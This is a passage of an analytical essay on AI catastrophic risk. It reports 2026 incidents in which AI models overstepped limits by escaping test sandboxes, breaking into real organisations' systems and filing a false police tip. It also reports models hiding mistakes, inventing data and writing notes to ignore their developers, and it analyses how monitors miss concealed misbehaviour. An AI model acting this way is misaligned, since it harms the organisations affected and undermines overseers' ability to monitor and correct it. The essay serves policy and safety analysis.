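Christiano's reply is convincing about failures that work the same way in weak and strong systems, much as the fallout from one hydrogen bomb was a good warning about the fallout from many. It is less convincing about failures that depend on the system's judgment of its chances of succeeding, because a more capable model may recognize that the fake opportunity is fake and decline it for that reason. Researchers would then need to examine what the model is computing as well as how it behaves.

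A similar disagreement arises in formal work on learning when one mistake is final, where success depends on how far lessons from one situation apply to another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail at the most important point, while OpenAI expects them to apply well enough if each step is small. Experiments on weak systems cannot fully resolve this, because the dispute is about whether results from weak systems apply to strong ones.

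### Preparing to absorb the damage

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world through people and organizations. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might overpower its makers. A hospital takes years to change how it treats patients, even if the software is ready today, and in the meantime doctors and regulators can see what goes wrong.

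They apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of anything important, and that one without the common sense to interpret such an instruction would fail in those jobs first.

They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Models often lack the context needed to identify a harmful request. A polite email asking a colleague to open a document may be routine or part of a fraud. A filter in the recipient's email program can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. They also warn that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since a flaw in one model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

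Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will speed up its own development. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI has effects, and they criticize the belief that superintelligence would simply remove this limit. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defenses.

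This approach resembles Wildavsky's and has the same weakness, because the resources a society needs to recover may not survive the disaster. Resilience can be the main defense only if slow adoption keeps failures small. That assumes AI systems mostly get only the access people choose to give them.

### What went wrong in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested that assumption. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data for other developers. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

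Other companies learned from this quickly. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had compromised real organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

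The evidence about the models' goals is ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise has made a different error from one that knows the company is real. Better network settings would prevent the first error in a test, but would not correct the second in a model already in use.

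The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate does not indicate how often the same would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the model to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that protect the released versions.

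Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behavior that the company considered much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Its models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits on what they could read. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

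One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used a form on it to suggest that it might have information about the murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

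Other failures also took months to reach the people who could act on them. The table compares the false tip with Anthropic's fourth break-in and the earliest of six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September.

| Incident | When it happened | What ended the delay | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of task data to a public website by an OpenAI model | October 2025 | OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026 | 11 months |
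| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August 2026 | 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

These delays did little harm because the problems did not grow in the meantime. They would have mattered much more if a model had copied itself to other computers or someone had used it to design a pathogen. New generations of AI can also appear within months of each other, so a lesson that takes 11 months to emerge may come too late for the next model.

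The companies changed their networks, training and release plans. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests and began modifying its training to make such behavior less likely. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training. In September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

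*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts argue basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests the failures were ordinary lapses with ordinary remedies. But the break-in at Hugging Face also counts against their view, because the models took access that nobody had chosen to give them. OpenAI's own explanation includes both kinds of cause, saying that its safeguards were inadequate and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

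### What small failures leave unknown

All of these harms were recoverable. The companies survived, kept control of their models and could investigate, and the organizations affected could repair their systems. That makes the incidents good evidence that developers can learn from failures of this size. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* why conclusions about larger failures are much harder to draw. In one typical path to an existential catastrophe, a dangerous process has real effects, spreads widely, defeats attempts to stop it, devastates civilization and then prevents recovery. Each stage needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 had real effects, but none spread widely.

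The mild AI failures seen so far do not prove that extinction is near or that the worst possible harm is small. When a model breaks into a company during a test, the incident shows that the model can escape one set of controls, but not what it would do with more ability or whether people could stop it.

Searching old records can only partly fill the gap. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16.

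Even if a search of 481 million transcripts missed nothing, a worse case could still occur later. By the 3/n rule, finding no worse case in that many transcripts rules out only rates above about 1 in 160 million, and at that rate the next 481 million would contain about three. The rule also assumes that the next transcripts come from similar models, but AI research aims to build more capable ones.

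Developers are also more likely to find failures that a model makes no effort to hide. Two of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved concealment. In one, models tried to hide their mistakes during training and invented missing data. In the other, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its working notes, including one to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI caught both, but nobody can know how many cases it missed.

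Correcting only the failures that people notice could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves openly 1,000 times a month and secretly 10 times, and monitors catch 99 per cent of the open cases and 10 per cent of the secret ones, or 991 cases in all. If training then reduces each kind of misbehavior by the percentage that was caught, the next month there are 10 open cases and 9 secret ones, of which the monitors find about 11. Detected cases have fallen by 99 per cent and secret misbehavior by 10 per cent.

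The example assumes that training against open misbehavior does not reduce secret misbehavior. There is some reason to hope otherwise, because OpenAI found that improving a model on tests based on real incidents also made its behavior safer in use. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute, among other things, whether this would hold for a model skilled at hiding misbehavior.

### Laws for learning and laws for prevention

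Companies voluntarily disclosed most of what the public knows about these failures. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. OpenAI has promised to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can take longer.

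American states have begun to require reports of some AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports let a regulator see patterns across companies, much as aviation authorities do with crashes. To prepare for harm before it occurs, SB 53 also makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

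The deadlines do little to prevent the longest delays. California's deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so the January break-in could have gone unreported for seven months without violating the rule. Only better monitoring, not a shorter deadline, would have reduced that delay.

Several of the incidents might not have counted under SB 53. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and it covers stolen models and loss of control if someone dies or is injured. One category requires no victim. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder falls far short of these thresholds. The law therefore captures disasters better than near misses, although near misses allow people to learn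 with the least harm.

The table compares the law's definition of catastrophic risk with thresholds for more serious harm.

| Source of the threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Grey and Segerie's "catastrophic" risks | About 820 million affected | None given |
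| Bostrom's civilizational devastation | 1.23 billion killed | World output more than halved for over a decade |

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments then brought its definitions into line with California's. OpenAI uses similar figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The document notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

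None of the legal thresholds separates recoverable from unrecoverable harm. The billion-dollar damage threshold equals about five minutes of world output. NotPetya did ten times that much damage, and the faulty polio vaccine of 1955 severely paralyzed more than three times as many people as the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, yet society recovered from both and fixed what had failed. Bostrom's threshold, measured in deaths, is about 25 million times SB 53's.

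A low threshold suits a law meant to promote learning, because the law then applies to failures while there is still time to correct them. The same threshold would be a poor trigger for drastic preventive powers, since a large industrial accident would justify the same response as the end of civilization. When people argue about the two kinds of law together, the word "catastrophic" can obscure this difference.

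SB 53 also counts harm per incident. Thirty AI-assisted attacks that each killed 40 people would kill 1,200 in total, but none would reach the threshold. A gradual transfer of power to AI systems might never reach it either. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper.

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act takes the preventive approach of acting before anyone is harmed. The bill, which was not yet law in early December 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But a regulator would face the same difficulty as the developers, who have found that models can pass every test and still misbehave in use.

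Approval would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, and one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was a research model the company never intended to release. If a system could overpower humanity, it might do so during training or testing, before its developer had applied for permission to sell it. A law to prevent this would have to apply much earlier.

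OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training before they continue it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make these arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody foresaw.
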